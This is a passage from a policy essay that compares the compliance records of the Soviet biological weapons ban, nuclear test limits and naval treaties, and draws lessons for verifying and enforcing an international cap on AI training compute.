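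It is harder to establish what the Soviet Union gained. It never used the weapons in a major war. Because it kept them secret, they couldn't frighten anyone, and the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The violation was enormous but appears to have brought no strategic advantage. The convention survived partly for that reason, so we can learn little from its survival about whether a ban could survive a violation that did bring an advantage.

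### Did states comply because the limits asked little of them?

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading too much into a good compliance record. They argued that states usually keep their treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They called the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth". A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable (a larger T − C in the deterrence formula), so it needs stronger enforcement.

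The 150-kiloton cap fits this argument well, because it was shallow and both sides seem to have respected it. The biological weapons ban fits too. It required nothing new of the United States, which had already stopped its program, but a great deal of the Soviet Union, which had just decided to expand its own. With no inspections and no real penalty, the Soviet Union cheated. The battleship limits fit less well, because they were deep and the navies mostly kept to them for over a decade. But the limits also saved every government a lot of money, which made compliance worth more.

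Downs and his co-authors were criticising the work of Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that treaty breaches mostly come from unclear rules, a lack of capacity or slow adjustment, and rarely from a calculated decision to cheat. Governments seldom impose sanctions for breaking a treaty, so sanctions can't be the main reason for compliance. Chayes and Chayes recommended openness, help and procedures for settling disputes.

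Had the United States punished the Soviet Union in the 1980s over the yields of its nuclear tests, it would probably have punished a country that was complying. Better data resolved the dispute. But data and dialogue would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose managers knew what the rules were. An AI agreement would need both a way to clear up honest disputes and a penalty for deliberate cheating.

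A shallow treaty can also prepare the way for a deeper one. The threshold treaty left seismic stations and habits of sharing data that later helped to monitor the complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine think it also delayed that ban, because opponents of further limits used the dispute over yields to stall through the 1980s.

For AI, the warning from Downs and his co-authors applies most clearly to a high cap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fit under Anthony Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, so two years of compliance with it would be little evidence that everyone would also comply with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

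### How far the cases carry over to AI

The cases are most useful for learning how governments handle doubtful evidence. The United States accused the Soviet Union on the basis of a mistaken correction, missed the full extent of a huge biological programme for 14 years, and took more than five years to make a detailed public case against China. Two years into the invented example, the cap gives members 4.4 months to detect and answer a breach. Under an AI agreement with that little time, governments would have to act far faster than they did in any of these disputes.

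None of the cases tests whether inspections and threats can hold back a government that expects cheating to bring lasting control over its rival. An extra cruiser, a 200-kiloton test and a secret stock of anthrax all left the other side able to defend itself. The Soviet case is still discouraging, because it suggests that a state may cheat even when the gain is small.

Secret AI training would also be harder to notice than a nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries detect an explosion without the testing country's permission, but a hidden data centre with a few thousand chips sends out no comparable signal. Each new nuclear test also gives monitors another chance to detect a violation, whereas a second training run in the same hidden building may add hardly any risk of being caught.

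The nuclear test ban became easier to verify between the Academies' reports of 2002 and 2012, because monitoring improved while the yields needed to develop new strategic weapons stayed much the same. With AI, however, better algorithms make the inspectors' task harder every year.

Of the three cases, only nuclear testing had both a cap and a ban on the same activity. The comparison between them is loose because the cap dates from the Cold War and the ban came after it ended. The ban also never entered into force, so nobody knows how well its inspections would have worked. Historians can count only the violations that somebody eventually discovered, which probably makes past detection look better than it was.
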